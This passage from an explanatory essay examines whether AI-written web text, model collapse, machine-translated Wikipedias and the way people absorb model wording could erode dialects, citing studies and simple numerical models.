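In the simple model, a is a fraction of the words in new text, which none of these studies measured. Bestvater and colleagues come closest, with a figure of over a third of recent pages. But Pew Research Center notes that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and that those pages are not a random sample. Some of the pages also contain human writing that AI only edited. For English, 30 per cent is therefore a reasonable guess for a, but it is probably too high for most other languages.

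Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text is most common on the least connected sites, at 27.5 per cent of pages, compared with 11.6 per cent on the most connected ones. The less connected sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. None of these studies recorded which variety the pages were in before or after AI text appeared, so they don't show whether AI is replacing dialect. It could be replacing some, since people like these might use more dialect than a government press office, but a hair salon's website was probably in the standard already. The second link is well documented for web text in general, but its effect on dialect text is an inference.

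### What happens when models train on model output

Developers already train deliberately on a lot of model output, such as the synthetic text in Olmo 3 and the pages that Su and colleagues had a model rewrite. They also collect it unintentionally from the web. The main worry is model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous one's output and the results get worse or less varied. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the best-known study, by Shumailov and colleagues in 2024, which found that rare events in the original data disappear first, a stage they called early collapse. In late collapse, the output narrows until it no longer resembles the original data.

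Chance alone can cause early collapse. Suppose people use a construction in one sentence in 1,000, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 1,000 sentences. The probability that none of them contains the construction is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. If the next model trains only on those sentences, it cannot learn the construction, and neither can its successors. A construction used in one sentence in ten would almost certainly survive.

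This kind of accident is unlikely to remove a whole dialect from a web-sized corpus, where even AAE's tiny share can exceed a billion tokens. It is more likely to remove rare features of a dialect, such as the AAE sentences beginning with a negative verb that Deas and colleagues seldom found in C4. The larger risk to a dialect as a whole is that models consistently underuse it, which a low k represents.

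Whether collapse happens depends largely on whether developers keep the human text. According to the theory described in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), variety inevitably disappears if each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but training can remain stable if the output is added to a growing collection that still includes the human text. The last row of the simple model's table shows the case where output replaces the earlier data, and the dialect's share shrinks to a fifth of its previous size every round.

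Researchers disagree about how well the old human text protects models from collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work showing that adding model output to the old data, rather than replacing it, stops errors from growing without limit, and other work arguing that this only delays collapse. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that under standard statistical assumptions a model can avoid collapse even as the human fraction of its data shrinks towards zero. They also proved that when some of those assumptions fail, collapse can be arbitrarily fast, even with all the original data still in the training set.

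There is more agreement that new human text helps. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that adding it regularly prevents collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that training stays stable if the share of human text is high enough. In the simple model, new human text stops the dialect's share from falling to zero. Developers can also use detectors to give machine text less weight, but this doesn't bring back what people have stopped writing.

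Part of the disagreement is over definitions. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) notes that some researchers count any increase in a model's average error as collapse, while others mean the loss of rare forms. A model can lose a dialect while its average error barely changes. Suppose a dialect makes up 0.1 per cent of the test text, and a model's loss on it doubles from 3 nats to 6 while its loss on everything else stays at 3. The average rises only to 3.003, which a developer tracking the average would not notice. A proof that average error stays bounded therefore gives little assurance that a model will retain a dialect.

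*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) says that researchers are still investigating when any of this affects large language models in practice. None of these experiments follows a dialect through several generations of models. One could start with the mixed corpora proposed earlier for testing the effect of dialect text, train each new model partly on the last one's output, and measure how often the dialect appears in each model's output.

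### Wikipedias that machines filled

The best-documented case of machine text entering a dialect's training data began before ChatGPT. Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation*, examined the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, which had 1.62 million articles, nearly 400,000 more than the Wikipedia in Modern Standard Arabic. One user had created 88.57 per cent of the Egyptian Arabic articles and another 7 per cent. Both had used simple templates and Google Translate to turn English content into Arabic, without checking the results. Wikimedia's global administrators removed both users' local administrator rights in 2020.

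The articles are short and repetitive. By the study's totals, 55 per cent had fewer than 50 words, although its text gives 46 per cent. On a measure of vocabulary variety, the Egyptian edition scored 46, compared with 71 for the standard Arabic edition and 90 for the Moroccan one, which has fewer than 10,000 articles. Much of the text may not be in Egyptian Arabic, since Google Translate usually produces standard Arabic. In an earlier study by the same researchers, models trained on template-translated or bot-written articles did worse than models trained on human-written ones.

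Developers have since used the Egyptian Wikipedia to build Egyptian models. *Nile-Chat* (2025), which describes a different model from El Mekki and colleagues' NileChat, lists a September 2024 copy among its data. That copy had over 1.6 million pages and about 80 million words, so it included the translated articles. The data also included 201 million words from Egyptian forums, so machine translation may have had only a modest influence. *Jais 2* (2026) reports using the Egyptian Wikipedia as a source of examples for translating long documents between Egyptian, standard Arabic and English.

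The second and third links have therefore both occurred for at least one dialect, though the text came from an older kind of machine translation, not a chatbot. The simple model omits a problem seen in this case. The machine text was labeled as Egyptian, so it made the dialect look more plentiful in any count that relied on the label, but it lowered the quality of what a language model could learn from text with that label.

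Developers routinely train language models on Wikipedia, but *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) cites findings that some other editions in languages with little digital text contain machine translations that native speakers can't understand. In September 2025, a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee announced that the Greenlandic edition would close. According to the decision, reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, its machine-generated articles were often nonsense and could misrepresent the language. Only one or two of the roughly 60,000 Greenlandic speakers had contributed in two decades.

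The Greenlandic Wikipedia shows that a variety is vulnerable when people have written very little in it. A few people with a translation tool can quickly produce more text than its writers. In the simple model, *a* is then close to 100 per cent for text in that variety, even if models write only a quarter of the web. Greenlandic is an official language with its own standard, so its Wikipedia is not evidence that a standard is replacing a dialect.

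### Whether people pick up a model's forms

The fourth link matters most, because it could reduce how much dialect people write. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested how a model's suggestions affect people's writing. They recruited 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Everyone wrote short texts about a favourite food, a festival or holiday, and a public figure, plus an email asking for leave. About half saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words, which they could accept with the tab key.

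Common suggestions included "is pizza because" and "is christmas because". Text from accepted suggestions made up 53 per cent of the average Indian essay and 42 per cent of the average American one. The average similarity between Indian and American essays, measured with an embedding model, rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. Most of the change was towards American writing. Suggestions made Indian essays more like American essays written without them (an effect size of 0.22), and made American essays more like Indian essays written without them by about half as much (0.12).

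Agarwal and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell which country a writer came from. When people wrote with suggestions, its accuracy fell from 90.6 to 83.5 per cent on all the essays, and from 82.9 to 60 per cent on the emails alone. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55 per cent of the emails written with suggestions, so the classifier could barely tell the two groups apart. The emails didn't mention pizza or Christmas, so this is good evidence that the suggestions changed more than the topics. Fewer mistakes don't seem to explain the drop either, because grammatical errors did not fall significantly in the Indian essays.

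However, the experiment did not measure dialect grammar or vocabulary, and the embeddings combine style with content. It also did not test whether people kept writing differently once the suggestions stopped. Essays will resemble each other when half of each comes from the same model. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that model wording enters what people publish, but it only weakly supports the claim that they adopt that wording as their own.

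*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found a similar pattern in English research abstracts, where traces of the author's first language have become weaker since language models arrived. The traces weakened further when a model rewrote every abstract, but this is an upper bound on the effect because real authors use such tools selectively. Here too, models may be writing some of the text.

Speech is a better test of adoption than writing, because people can't paste a model's words into a conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since updated with recordings up to April 2026) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be unscripted. It estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's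 release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44 per cent more common in science and technology podcasts than this estimate. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT most favoured, 28 became more common.

The rise in "delve" did not last. In the most recent months, its use in those podcasts was 15 per cent below the estimate, possibly because people had come to associate it with AI. Newer models also use the word less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common.

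*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but did not estimate how common those words would have become without language models. It suggests that models may have amplified words that were already spreading. That explanation is less likely for the podcast results, because Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis with earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release and found no rise.

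They also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

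Applying these results to dialect would be a large step. Both "mug" and "cup" are standard, and choosing one reveals little about the speaker. A habitual "be" or a Bavarian spelling often signals where someone comes from and whom they are talking to. If people drop "delve" because it makes them sound like a machine, dialect writers may keep their own forms for the same reason. But a writer who sees a model "correct" the same dialect phrase every day could start to avoid it.

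People may also switch varieties without adopting any particular form. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), on the Chinese variety Hakka, suggests that poor AI support encourages speakers to switch to a better-supported language, leaving less Hakka text for later models to learn from. The paper treats the effect on communities as an open empirical question and notes that AI help could also increase writing in Hakka.

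A small change to the simple model shows why the fourth link matters. In the changed version, a is still 30 per cent and k is still 0.2, but in each round people also move their own writing a tenth of the way towards the mix they see online. The variety's share of human writing then halves in about 30 rounds and keeps falling, because nothing in the model raises it again.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which each writer has a fixed preferred style, which limits how far their writing moves towards the language model's style. Each writer settles on a compromise between the two. Suppose one writer would like to use a dialect feature in 80 per cent of sentences and another in none, and both give equal weight to their own preference and the language model's style.

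| The model they use | First writer | Second writer | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No model | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Never uses the feature and never changes | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| Retrained on both writers, copying their average | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Retrained on both writers, with k = 0.2 | 42% | 2% | 22% |

Thejaswi and colleagues' results cover the second and third rows. Retraining preserves the average but leaves the writers as similar to each other as a fixed model would. The last row adds the simple model's underuse of dialect, which removes most of the benefit of retraining. The feature still survives, because the first writer still wants to use it.

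No study has measured whether dialect writers' preferences stay fixed when they use a model every day. Arabic speakers have long read and written a formal variety without using it at home, a situation called diglossia, which gives some reason to think that preferences in speech would stay fixed. Dialect writing has a shorter history, and much of it depends on people typing messages and posts the way they talk, which a model can now draft for them.
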